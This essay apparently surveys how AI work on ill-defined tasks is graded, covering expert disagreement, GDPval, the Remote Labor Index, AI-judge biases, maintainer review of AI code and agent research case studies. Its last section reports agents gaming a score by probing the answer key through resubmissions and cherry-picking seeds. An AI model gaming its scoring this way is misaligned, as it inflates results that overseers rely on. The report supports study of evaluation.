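The physicians have the highest raw agreement in the table and the GDPval experts have the lowest of the human graders, but the GDPval experts rank first after the correction. The rows are only loosely comparable, because a criterion, a piece of office work and a research paper are very different things to judge. Corrected agreement can be higher than in the table. It was 0.51 for physicians in *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of HealthBench. Agreement can also be low outside AI evaluation. Borgohain and Mariathas cite field trials in which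 psychiatrists diagnosing major depression reached a kappa of only 0.28.

The conference reviewers were better at identifying weak papers than at choosing the best ones. In 2021, when one committee rejected a paper, the other had only a 15% chance of accepting it. But one committee picked 29 papers for talks and other special attention, the other picked 25, and only 3 papers were on both lists. This fits the earlier suggestion that management plans may become harder to grade as they improve.

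Agreement doesn't show that a verdict is right. Cortes and Lawrence note that two committees could agree perfectly by counting each paper's references. Among the accepted 2014 papers, they found almost no correlation (0.05) between reviewers' scores and later citations. Among the rejected papers, higher scores did go with more citations. Citations are only a proxy for quality, and the accepted papers' scores may have been too similar for a link to show. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites both experiments in arguing that acceptance by a conference is weak evidence that an AI can do research. It adds that a developer can submit many AI-written papers and mention only the ones that got in.

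### Noise and different standards

Experts can disagree because they make mistakes or because they care about different things. Either could produce the 71% figure, as two hypothetical groups of experts show.

| | Same standard, random mistakes | Different standards, no mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| How the experts differ | Each gives the wrong verdict 18% of the time | 18% of them apply the opposite standard |
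| Two experts agree | 71% of the time | 71% of the time |
| An expert repeats an earlier verdict | 71% of the time | Always |
| A majority of five gives the usual verdict | 96% of the time | 96% of the time |
| What a very large panel finds | The right answer | The more popular standard |

Adding more graders helps only with random mistakes. A company could distinguish these from consistent differences in judgment by asking the same people to grade the same work again some weeks later, without reminding them of their first verdict. The finance director and the head of support would probably each give the same verdict again.

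These studies rule out the simple explanation that graders disagree only because some are harsher than others. Harshness accounts for only 2.4% of the variation in the HealthBench verdicts. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven most unusual physicians, disagreement fell by just 0.06 percentage points. Cortes and Lawrence removed the effect of reviewers' general harshness from their scores and found that half of the remaining variation was particular to the reviewer. Some of that half is presumably error, and some comes from different ideas about what makes a paper novel or important.

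More reviewers would make conference decisions more consistent, but perhaps not as much as a simple model predicts. Cortes and Lawrence simulated committees with three independent reviewers per paper, and these shared about 63% of their accepted papers. The real committees shared about half. The 2014 sample was small enough that chance could explain the gap, but the much larger 2021 experiment had nearly the same result. For 24 papers in the 2021 experiment, both committees were unanimous but reached opposite decisions.

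Better information can also reduce disagreement. In HealthBench, missing context or an ambiguous question more than doubled the odds that physicians would disagree about an answer. Real medical uncertainty made no difference, perhaps because physicians can agree that an answer should admit the uncertainty. But missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most of the disagreement would remain even if the cases were clearer.

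### Comparing two documents or scoring each one

Graders may also agree more, or judge better, if asked a different question. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *JudgmentBench* with 51 lawyers (median experience 10 years) and 30 tasks from the legal AI company Harvey, such as drafting a reply to a court filing. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write an "excellent", a "good" and an "intermediate" response to each task by varying its instructions on six qualities, including precision and depth of analysis. For each task, a lawyer either compared the three responses two at a time or scored each one with a rubric written by legal experts. The researchers checked which method produced rankings closer to the intended order.

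| | Comparing two documents | Scoring with a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Median time per evaluation | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |
| One lawyer ranks the better version higher | 67% | 54% |
| All lawyers' verdicts together do so | 91% | 57% |
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.91 | 0.15 |

(Rank correlation is 1 if the order is exactly right and −1 if it is exactly reversed.)

Combining lawyers' verdicts helped a lot with comparisons. About 17 lawyers judged each combination of task and quality levels, and if each has an independent 67% chance of being right, a majority will be right about 93% of the time. Combining rubric scores barely helped, because if a difference between two documents isn't covered by the rubric, it won't show up in any lawyer's score. More scores only give a more precise measure of what earns points under the rubric. In about three-quarters of single-criterion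 comparisons, the better and worse versions earned the same points.

However, the excellent version was longer in 99.3% of pairs. To test whether length affected the lawyers' choices, the researchers had the model rewrite the worse version to be longer than the excellent one, and 12 of the lawyers judged 300 such pairs again. The share who chose the excellent version fell from 70% to 44%.

If being longer helps a document as much as being shorter hurts it, these lawyers would choose the excellent version about 57% of the time when the lengths are equal. That is slightly above the 54% for rubrics, although the figures come from different sets of documents and length may affect rubric scores too. Favoring longer documents may be reasonable, since a longer legal memo may cover more of the issues, and the rewritten versions may have been better as well as longer. Still, the study's evidence that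 comparison is faster is much stronger than its evidence that comparison identifies better legal work.

The intended order also may not match true quality. Lawyers with four to seven years' experience chose the "better" version 74% of the time, compared with 56% for those with 20 or more years. The senior lawyers may have been less impressed by length, or they may have disagreed with the researchers about what makes a memo excellent. With only seven senior lawyers, the difference could also be due to chance.

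A comparison reveals less than a rubric about why one document is better, which matters if someone wants to improve the worse one. Yang and colleagues didn't train a model on verdicts from comparisons or rubrics, so their result doesn't conflict with Gunjal and colleagues' finding that rubrics make better rewards than plain ratings.

### Rubrics from experts and from models

A rubric's author can matter as well. Gupta and Chandwani (2026), in *LH-Bench*, studied 92 runs in which AI agents turned designs from Figma, a design program, into working web pages. Three AI judges, from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, scored how each agent had gone about the work. With eight rubrics that a language model had written, the judges' average kappa was 0.46. With four rubrics from experienced front-end engineers, it was 0.60. (This version of kappa counts large differences in score more heavily than small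 ones.)

The engineers' rubrics referred to events a judge can find in the record of the run, such as the agent setting up a shared file of colours and styles before building the parts of the page. That probably made the rubrics easier to apply consistently. But there were also half as many, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the engineers' expertise.

These figures also measure only how far AI judges agree with each other. When Gupta and Chandwani compared the AI scores for individual runs with a human expert's judgements, kappa was only 0.08 for the finished pages and 0.06 for the process. The AI judges therefore shared a fairly consistent standard that differed from the expert's. Averaged over many runs, one of the three agents came out worse than the other two in both the human and AI verdicts. A company could reasonably use such judges to choose between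 products, but not to decide whether a particular page is good enough to publish.

### Biases of AI judges

Some of the gap between AI judges and people comes from preferences that have little to do with quality. In the legal study, researchers tried to predict each judge's choices using only surface features, such as word count, sentence length and the number of headings. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the predictions scored 0.75 for GPT-5.4-mini, 0.67 for the lawyers and 0.57 for GPT-5.4. So AI judges vary a lot in how superficial they are, and they are not always more superficial than people.

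Claude Opus 4.8 chose the intended better version in 89% of comparisons, far more often than the lawyers did. This result is hard to interpret because always choosing the longer document would have scored 99%. The model may be very good at recognising legal quality, or it may favour longer documents.

The direction of the bias can also depend on the method. Longer documents give a judge more to reward but also more to penalise. When GPT-5.4 scored the same documents with rubrics, it gave the better versions more points for what they included but deducted more for faults, so it ranked the better version higher only 43% of the time, worse than guessing.

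AI judges may also favour work from their own developer. OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval agreed with experts less often when it judged capable OpenAI models, and Patwardhan and colleagues link this to earlier evidence that models prefer their own answers. Gupta and Chandwani found a similar pattern on tasks where agents produced educational videos and presentations. Human experts preferred the Codex and Gemini agents equally often, each in 34% of comparisons, while the AI judge preferred Gemini in 48% and Codex in 33%. Gupta and Chandwani suspect that the judge gave too much weight to polish and too little to accurate content. But the judge was Gemini 3.1 Pro, which also powered the Gemini agent, so it may also have favoured its own style.

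### How an AI judge can hide a disagreement

Developers often defend an AI judge by showing that it agrees with experts about as often as experts agree with each other. HealthBench reports this result for GPT-4.1. But on English cases that overlap with HealthBench, *JHealthBench-L* found that agreement between its AI graders and physicians was about 0.67, compared with 0.73 among the physicians. Even when an AI judge matches the experts' level of agreement, its grades can hide what the experts disagree about.

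Suppose 60% of a company's managers would choose the cheaper of two reorganisation plans, and 40% would choose the one that keeps more of the experienced staff. Two managers picked at random would agree 52% of the time. An AI judge that has learned to predict what most managers would choose picks the cheaper plan every time, so it agrees with a random manager 60% of the time. Its developer could truthfully say that it agrees with managers more often than they agree with each other.

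The judge's scores would then not show that 40% of the managers object. Running the judge a thousand times would produce the same verdict each time, which would look like certainty. Adding more AI judges that had learned from the same managers wouldn't help, because they would all apply the majority's standard. A company that used the judge to choose among hundreds of plans would consistently favour low costs over experienced staff, even though nobody had decided that it should.

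To avoid this, the company could record who gave each verdict and report the split along with the average. It could also use one judge to score plans only on cost and another to score them only on how many experienced staff are likely to stay. Each judge would have a clearer job, and the managing director would have to decide openly how much each score should count.

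## Tests in which professionals judge AI work

Asking experts is the most direct way to find out how good AI is at work that has no agreed measure of success, even though experts often disagree about the same piece of office work. OpenAI did this on a large scale with GDPval, whose graders agreed with each other about 71% of the time. Later tests have used harder projects, and some have replaced the experts with AI judges.

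### How GDPval works

GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, industrial engineers and audio technicians. OpenAI took the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP and picked the occupations in each with the highest total pay among those done mostly on a computer. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from work they had done. One task is to make a one-page stage plan for a touring band, showing where every microphone, amplifier and monitor goes. The average task takes a professional about seven hours.

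Patwardhan and colleagues ran their blind expert comparisons on 220 of the tasks. Each model attempted each task three times, and three experts judged each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took over an hour, so grading a single model takes about a year of one person's working time.

Claude Opus 4.1, the best model tested in September 2025, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. The grading wasn't perfectly blind, because models have recognisable styles and Grok 4's name occasionally appeared in its work.

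Appearance affected the results. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors. Its win rate rose by 5 percentage points when the researchers told it to convert its files to images and inspect them before submitting, and gave it similar advice. Some of the gap between AI and professionals was therefore easy to close without better analysis. Layout is still part of the job, though, and a client could reasonably object to slides with text running off the edge.

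A win rate also doesn't show how bad the losses are. The researchers asked other experts to review tasks that GPT-5 had lost. These experts rated about 29% of the losing deliverables as bad or catastrophic, including about 3% as catastrophic, a category that includes giving a wrong diagnosis or recommending fraud. In another 23% of cases, they thought GPT-5's version was better.

Suppose a model loses half of its comparisons and 3% of those losses are catastrophic, so that 1.5% of its work is catastrophic. If each catastrophic mistake costs $50,000, these mistakes cost an average of $750 per task, while the 220 tasks are worth about $400 each on average. A model could match professionals in a test like this and still be a bad choice for work where rare mistakes are very expensive.

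### What checking costs in practice

GDPval also gives figures that help in choosing between using an AI and doing the work by hand. On average, a professional's work on one of the 220 tasks cost $361, and an expert's review of the AI's version took 109 minutes and cost $86. Checking therefore cost about a quarter as much as doing the work, which supports Christiano's view that checking is usually easier, at least for tasks of this kind.

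Patwardhan and colleagues calculated the cost of trying the AI once, reviewing the result, and having the professional do the task if the result isn't good enough:

$$\text{cost} = M + R + (1 - w)H$$

Here $M$ is the cost of running the model, $R$ is the cost of the review, $H$ is the cost of doing the work by hand, and $w$ is how often the model's work beats the professional's. For GPT-5, the total is about $1 + $86 + 0.61 × $361, or $307.

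| Model | Win rate | Savings factor without checking | Savings factor with checking and redoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172 | 0.90 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 480 | 1.13 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474 | 1.18 |

(A factor of 2 would mean that using the AI costs half as much as doing the work by hand. A factor below 1 means it costs more.)

GPT-5 was 474 times cheaper than a professional, but checking and redoing its work reduced the saving to about 15%. Because each review costs $86, a model has to win about 24% of the time to break even. Even a model that always won would be only about four times cheaper than a professional if an expert kept checking everything. Better models therefore bring large savings only if people also check less or find cheaper ways to check.

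These figures probably understate the AI's usefulness in one respect, because they count only outright wins as successes, and a company may be happy with a tie or slightly worse work. They overstate it in another, because they assume that the reviewer's verdict is right. The researchers acknowledge that the calculation also leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

### What GDPval leaves out

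GDPval excludes much of what makes office work ill-defined. Its tasks don't require communication with other people, private personal data, a company's own software, or extensive tacit knowledge, meaning things people know from experience and haven't written down. Each request contains everything the model needs, whereas in real jobs people often have to work out what the task is.

Patwardhan and colleagues tested how much this matters by cutting the requests to 42% of their original length on average. The shorter versions left out details such as where to find particular data in the files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse on them, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. The researchers used an earlier set of tasks for this experiment, so the win rates aren't comparable with the main results. They tested only GPT-5, so the experiment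 doesn't show whether a professional given the same short requests would have done better.

Even the shorter requests in GDPval had a fixed goal. Somebody knew where the data was and what the result should look like, and a model could in principle work this out. The manager who wanted to know why customers were leaving had not fully worked out her goal, and GDPval does not measure how well an AI would have helped her do so.

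In *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, criticises GDPval as a guide to job automation. It points out that GPT-5.2 matched professionals on GDPval soon after the test came out, yet the economic effects of AI remained muted. It attributes this gap to the need for benchmarks that run quickly and automatically, which favours clean, closed tasks over the messy ones in real jobs.

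The conclusion seems right, but neither argument for it is very strong. Muted economic effects could also mean that firms are slow to change how they work, as they were with electricity and computers. And GDPval's main results come from experts OpenAI paid to do the grading, not from automatic scoring. The better argument is that the tasks are well-defined and relatively self-contained, as Brand and Burnham (2026) found when they reviewed GDPval and two similar tests for Epoch AI in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* They expect progress on such tests to go along with real usefulness, but say that high scores would not imply that AI can do a whole job.

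### Harder projects and human graders

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is designed to measure how much paid remote work AI agents can do. The index contains 240 freelance projects in 23 fields, such as architecture, animation, data analysis and game development. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the projects represent over 6,000 hours of professional work, an average of more than 25 hours each. People compare each agent's result with what a paid professional produced for the same brief, and the agent succeeds if they judge that a client would find its work at least as good.

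GPT-5.2, the model that reached parity on GDPval, succeeded on only 2.5% of these freelance projects. In both tests, people compared the AI's work with a professional's, so the difference in results must come mostly from the tasks. The projects are longer, and many require 3D models, video or music. They are not necessarily more ill-defined. For example, a grader can check whether a ring has the right stone in the right setting, although there is no formula for judging whether it looks professional.

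The scores have since risen fast. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that in mid-2026 GPT-5.5 succeeded on 6.3% of projects, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 on 15.8%. That is an increase from 6 successful projects to 38 in under eight months, far too large to be due to chance. Some of the increase comes from better tools around the models. For example, a critic agent now reviews the work as a demanding client would, and the worker agent revises it until the critic approves it or the budget runs out. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other two. Stronger models have come out since then, so the current rate is probably higher.

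A project's length is a poor guide to its difficulty. Success rates on GDPval fall steadily as tasks get longer, but on the Remote Labor Index they stay flat or rise slightly. Current models take minutes to finish some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours, but they can't do some jobs that a person can do quickly, such as transcribing music.

### What happened when an AI judge took over

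The Center for AI Safety also built an AI judge for the index. The judge opened both pieces of work in real applications and decided whether a client would accept the AI's version. The researchers tuned it so that, for four earlier systems, it accepted about as many projects as people had, and then used it on two newer models.

| Model | Success rate, human graders | Success rate, AI judge |
|---|---|---|
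| Four earlier systems, used for tuning | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

People accepted 15 of GPT-5.5's 240 projects, and the judge accepted about 43. Even if those included all 15 that people accepted, the judge wrongly accepted about 28, or roughly two-thirds of its total. It had looked accurate on the older systems partly because the researchers had set its threshold so that it accepted the right number of their projects.

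The researchers think the judge failed because grading these projects requires skill with professional software, which is also where the agents are weakest. In one project, a client wanted a photorealistic image of a redesigned bathroom based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 delivered a convincing picture made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and had no textures. To catch this, a judge had to open the model and look at it. This is an example of an AI checker sharing the weaknesses of the system it checks, as Catalini and colleagues warned.

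However, the judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90. An AI judge can therefore be useful for comparing models even when it is badly wrong about how good each one is.

### Where office-work tests stand in late 2026

This distinction matters because AI judges now grade two of the main tests of office work. Both are run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* reuses the 220 public GDPval tasks but compares models with each other and not with a professional. A panel of AI judges decides the winners, and the results become Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. On the usual chess scale, the chance that model A beats model B is

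$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the ratings. In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. The reference model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, has a fixed rating of 1600, so Opus 5.5 should beat it about 82% of the time. The three leaders are effectively tied, since a 10-point lead means winning only about 51% of comparisons and the margins of error are around 25 points.

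None of these ratings shows how the models compare with people. If every model produced work that a professional would reject, the best of them would still have a high rating. GDPval had a human standard, which was dropped from its AI-graded successor to get cheap, frequent results.

Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes a test that comes closer to the messiness of real work. It has 91 tasks from four projects that each last several weeks. People with experience at companies such as Google and McKinsey wrote the tasks, in fields that include data science, product management and corporate strategy. The AI being tested has to search through emails, Slack messages, meeting transcripts and data files that sometimes contradict each other, then produce work such as a financial model or a board presentation. The grading criteria cover both the requirements in the instructions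 and those hidden in the files.

At launch in June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the best results but met every criterion on only 3% of tasks. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model met more than half the criteria. Weaker models often missed relevant files or delivered nothing usable, while stronger ones more often overlooked some requirements. Newer models have since overtaken Fable 5. In early December, Claude Sonnet 5.5 ranked first on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* with a rating of 1811, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 (1796) and Claude Fable 5.2 (1781). These ratings don't show how many tasks each model now completes in full.

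AI models do all the judging here too. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains that one panel of three models marks the rubric criteria and another compares pairs of submissions on analysis and presentation. Each panel has one model from Anthropic, one from OpenAI and one from Google, to limit the advantage that any developer gets from its own judge. Only one judge from the panel decides each verdict, so the panel spreads out the judges' biases but doesn't correct individual mistakes. The judges also can't open the source files that a submission cites, so they can check whether a citation is specific but not whether it's true.

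| Test | Work | Standard of comparison | Graders | Leading result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 220 office tasks | A professional's work | Experts from the occupation | 47.6% wins or ties in September 2025; parity a few months later |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects | A professional's work | People | 15.8% success in mid-2026 |
| GDPval-AA v2.1 | The same 220 office tasks | Other models' work | AI judges | Rating of 1866 in November 2026 |
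| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | 91 tasks in four long projects | A rubric and other models' work | AI judges | Rating of 1811 in December 2026 |

The two AI-graded tests can give opposite results on whether a model has improved. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it scored about 90 points higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on AA-Briefcase but about 45 points lower on the version of GDPval-AA in use at the time. On AA-Briefcase, its analysis was better but its presentation was worse. Astra also took fewer steps per GDPval task (24 compared with 45), so it may have scored lower there simply because it did less work on each task. A buyer comparing the two models for office work would have got opposite answers in the same week, and the right answer would depend on how much the buyer cared about presentation.

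### Scoring the same software twice

Software is the standard example of work that a test can score, so it is useful for finding out how much automatic tests miss. In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* compared automatic and human grading on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, had an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt each task. The researchers then ran tests that the agent hadn't seen, which the project's developers had written for their own solutions.

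The agent passed the tests 38% of the time. The researchers also read 15 of its solutions and judged that the project could not accept any of them without substantial extra work. They estimated that fixing the four that had passed the tests would take an average of 26 minutes each, about a third of the time a developer needs for a whole task.

| Problem found by reviewers | 11 solutions that failed the tests | 4 solutions that passed |
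|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or similar errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems, such as code that is hard to read | 64% | 50% |

Passing the tests was good evidence that the main function worked, but it gave the reviewers almost no information about the rest. Four solutions is also a very small sample. If half of all passing solutions were acceptable, four in a row would still fail review about 6% of the time. The reviewers were also METR staff, not the projects' own developers, and both projects have unusually high standards.

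In March 2026, the same organisation published a larger study that avoided most of these problems. Four active maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project's code, reviewed 296 AI-written changes to three well-known Python projects. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark that scores code with automatic tests, and nearly all the changes had passed those tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written a change.

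Maintainers can also be inconsistent, so the researchers slipped in 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. To correct for this, the researchers divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate scored 50%.

Across the five models, the maintainers' scores were on average 35 percentage points below the test scores before this correction and 24 points below after it. The researchers conclude that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, even allowing for noise. (The two gaps imply rejection rates of about 61% without the correction and 42% with it.) The correction assumes that maintainers err only by rejecting good code. If they also accept some bad code, the true gap is larger.

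Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the problem or broke something else, which better tests could have caught. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, which is much harder to test for. So even checkable work has a part that depends on someone's judgement, and test scores are little help in assessing that part.

The agents had one attempt and no chance to revise after feedback, whereas a human developer usually gets comments and tries again. The study therefore doesn't show that AI was incapable of writing acceptable code. The researchers stress this, and think better instructions might solve many of the problems. The models are also old by now, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5 from late 2025.

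There are some signs that code quality improves along with test scores. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, many code changes went from failing the tests to being rejected only for their quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then did better on quality. Across all five models, maintainers' scores rose about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, but this difference mostly disappears when the comparison includes only the best model at each time. This is weak evidence either way on whether the part of the work that tests don't measure is improving more slowly.

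Benchmark designers have begun to grade code on whether a maintainer would accept it. FrontierCode 2.0, which Artificial Analysis now runs, does this for 132 coding tasks. It tests each solution and has an AI judge mark it against a rubric, and a solution that fails any essential check scores zero. Adding the rubric covers more of what maintainers care about, but it also makes the score depend on how well the AI judge can predict a maintainer's decision.

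### Building tests from real work

Another response is to test AI on work that somebody has just finished. Epoch AI recommends this as a supplement to benchmarks, and its newsletter's author tried it on three of his own tasks in early 2026. He judged each result only by whether he would use it.

In one professional's tests, Claude Code built a working website for a complicated economic model, but many of the model's predictions were wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article from data he supplied. His two rounds of feedback, with about forty comments, fixed some problems and created others, and he decided he would rather rewrite the article from scratch. He also asked AI agents to copy a finished article to another website. One copied the main text but invented the footnotes.

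The trial is small, the author was the only judge, and newer models would probably do better. But it adds two findings to those of the larger tests. Feedback didn't fix the article, so the lack of feedback in the maintainers' study may not fully explain that study's results. The agents also did badly on the copying task, even though anyone could check the result in minutes. Poor performance on real work is therefore not always due to a missing metric, because sometimes an AI can't operate the software.

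Some evaluation researchers have proposed a way to collect such tasks regularly. Before starting a piece of work, an engineer saves the state of the project and writes a short note about the goal. After the engineer finishes the work, an AI turns the note into full instructions and a list of criteria, and an agent attempts the same work from the saved state. An AI judge can then grade the result using the criteria, or the engineer can grade it.

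This approach is attractive because someone who has just done the work can grade quickly. The researchers expect grading to take less than 5% of the time that the work took, compared with 27% for a first review in GDPval. If they are right, companies could test new models on their own projects several times a year.

The scheme is weak for the most ill-defined work because the person who writes the full instructions already knows how the project turned out. For the manager's question about departing customers, the instructions would have told the AI to improve the setup process, and the AI would have skipped the hardest part. The engineer may also prefer solutions that resemble their own. According to the proposal, strategy documents and exploratory research will remain difficult to grade this way. Its suggestion is to give an agent a large project with a fairly clear goal, so that the agent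 has to set priorities and manage resources, and to grade only the final result.

### Work whose value shows later

All of these tests grade a finished product soon after someone hands it in. This works for a stage plan, which the band can use the same evening, but less well when a product's value depends on what happens afterwards. Test designers often exclude such work on purpose. For example, the Remote Labor Index leaves out projects that require long-term evaluation or direct contact with the client, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*.

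A model starts each AA-Briefcase task afresh, even though the projects last for weeks. For later weeks, every model may get the same standard version of the earlier work, regardless of what it produced itself. This keeps the comparison fair, since one early mistake doesn't ruin every later score. In a real project, though, a bad forecast in week one would lead to a bad budget in week three, and much of a good analyst's value lies in noticing the error before it affects the budget.

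An expert who grades a reorganisation plan is predicting how well it will work. Suppose that experts comparing two plans pick the one that will work better only 60% of the time. A model whose plans always worked better than a manager's would then win about 60% of its comparisons, and a model whose plans always worked worse would win about 40%. An 80% win rate would mean either that the model's plans are so much better that the difference is obvious on paper, or that the experts are also responding to something else, such as clear writing. The win rate alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

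A single document also can't show how its author would respond when things go wrong. If two of the new teams turn out to be overloaded in the first month, a manager who moves people quickly could make a mediocre plan work. Testing the AI on old projects doesn't solve this problem either. A company knows what happened after its reorganisation five years ago, but if an AI now proposes a different plan for the same department, there is no record of how many people would have resigned under that plan.

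## Case studies of agents given a research project or a business

Researchers can see how an AI responds when a plan goes wrong by giving it a whole project and letting it work for days or months. They have done this with scientific papers and with a small shop. Such trials take a lot of effort, so there are few, but each leaves a detailed record of what the AI tried and where it went wrong.

### Two unpublished papers

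Kirgis and colleagues wanted research questions whose answers an AI couldn't look up, so they took two from papers that collaborators had submitted to the NeurIPS conference but not yet made public. An agent received the central question of each paper, and one of the paper's authors graded the agent's version like a conference submission. This method, which they call a *shadow evaluation*, avoids some of the unreliability of ordinary peer review because each grader had spent months on the same question.

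The first question was whether a language model's personality can be broken down into separate traits that researchers can adjust by changing the model's internal numbers. The second was how to build an alarm for models that make predictions from tables of data, such as patient records. Such a model can become less accurate without anyone noticing when new data differs from the data it was trained on. The alarm had to go off when accuracy fell but not when the data changed harmlessly, and it had to work without the correct answers.

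The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenClaw, a general-purpose program that lets a model use tools. Each had $3,000 of model credits, further credits for renting processors, web access, and six days, including a one-day extension. The personality paper scored 2 out of 6 ("reject") and the alarm paper 1 ("strong reject").

The technical work went much better than the grades suggest. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and fixed all but one of the technical problems they met, although 9 of 11 colleagues had predicted before the experiment that an agent would get stuck in a loop of errors. The graders also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

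### Where the research went wrong

Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs and identified five kinds of failure. The first was poor judgement about what counts as good research. The alarm agent tested a handful of signals from inside the model, found that none helped, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, agreed from experience that these particular signals don't work, but called the conclusion "a huge leap".

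The agents also failed to solve problems creatively. When AI reviewers found serious flaws in their drafts, the agents mostly added caveats and made smaller claims. One reviewer eventually criticized a 40-line block of hedging against objections nobody had raised.

The agents also didn't go back and start again. The alarm agent rejected all six of its approaches within 14 hours and spent the remaining days on a paper about why they had failed. It could have passed the question to a new copy of the model that knew nothing about the failed attempts. However, its instructions required a paper and didn't offer the option of reporting that it had no good answer.

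Both agents also managed time and money badly. The personality agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. Both left more than half of their model credits unspent, and one declared its paper finished seven hours before the deadline, just after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again.

Finally, the agents lost track of their instructions. Both papers ran onto a tenth page despite a nine-page limit, which would have been enough for the conference to reject them unread. Each agent also had a credit for one paid review from the best reviewing tool available, but only one agent used it.

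These categories overlap. Settling on a method after 5 hours could be bad judgement, bad planning or a failure to follow the rules about exploration. What happened is much clearer than why, and the study's coauthors disagree about whether the underlying problem was a lack of creativity or an inability to let go of an early conclusion.

The AI reviews are some evidence for Christiano's view that checking is easier than doing. They included many of the human graders' objections, for example that the agent had hand-picked the personality traits it studied. But they listed the worst flaws alongside minor ones, and most gave a "weak reject" where the experts rejected the papers outright. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft, but since both papers were bad, a reviewer that rejects everything would have had the same record.

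The researchers repeated the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent program, Codex, to find out whether the model or the software was to blame. This agent made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours unused. It found a real dataset in which the data had shifted, whereas the first agent had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts. But its experiments were still too small to support firm conclusions, and it made no new contribution.

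Two rejected papers are weak evidence of how often agents would succeed. Twelve colleagues had predicted a median 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a "weak accept", and at that rate two papers would both fail 49% of the time. The logs and the graders' comments are better evidence, because they show particular mistakes that recurred with a different model.

The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. David Africa, who graded the personality paper, added in an aside, which he said he would leave out of a real review, that the agent had missed the point of his team's paper. An agent that made a different but equally good point might have faced the same complaint. Still, many of the objections, such as the one that the alarm paper's conclusion was unsupported, would hold no matter who had written the paper.

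The researchers acknowledge that some of the study's leads are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They published the reviews and survey answers so others could check their interpretation, and they plan to repeat the exercise on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.

### Research with a score to improve

Agents did much better in 2026 on alignment research that came with a score. Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, asked agents to find ways of training a strong model when its only teacher is a weaker one. This stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The score is the "performance gap recovered":

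$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{result} - \text{weak}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

Here "weak" is the weak teacher's accuracy, and "ceiling" is the strong model's accuracy when it trains on correct answers. With a teacher at 60% and a ceiling of 80%, a new method that reaches 75% scores 0.75.

The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

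The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and some exploited this. Some trained many copies of a model from different random starting points and kept whichever happened to score best. Others extracted parts of the answer key by changing one answer, resubmitting, and checking how the score changed. On a separate set of programming problems, agents ignored the weak teacher and ran the code to see if it worked. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. The researchers chose the chat task for the main experiment because it was harder to exploit, but the 0.97 is probably still somewhat inflated.

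The best method also worked on mathematics and programming problems, while another worked only on mathematics. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, it added half a point, which could be due to chance.

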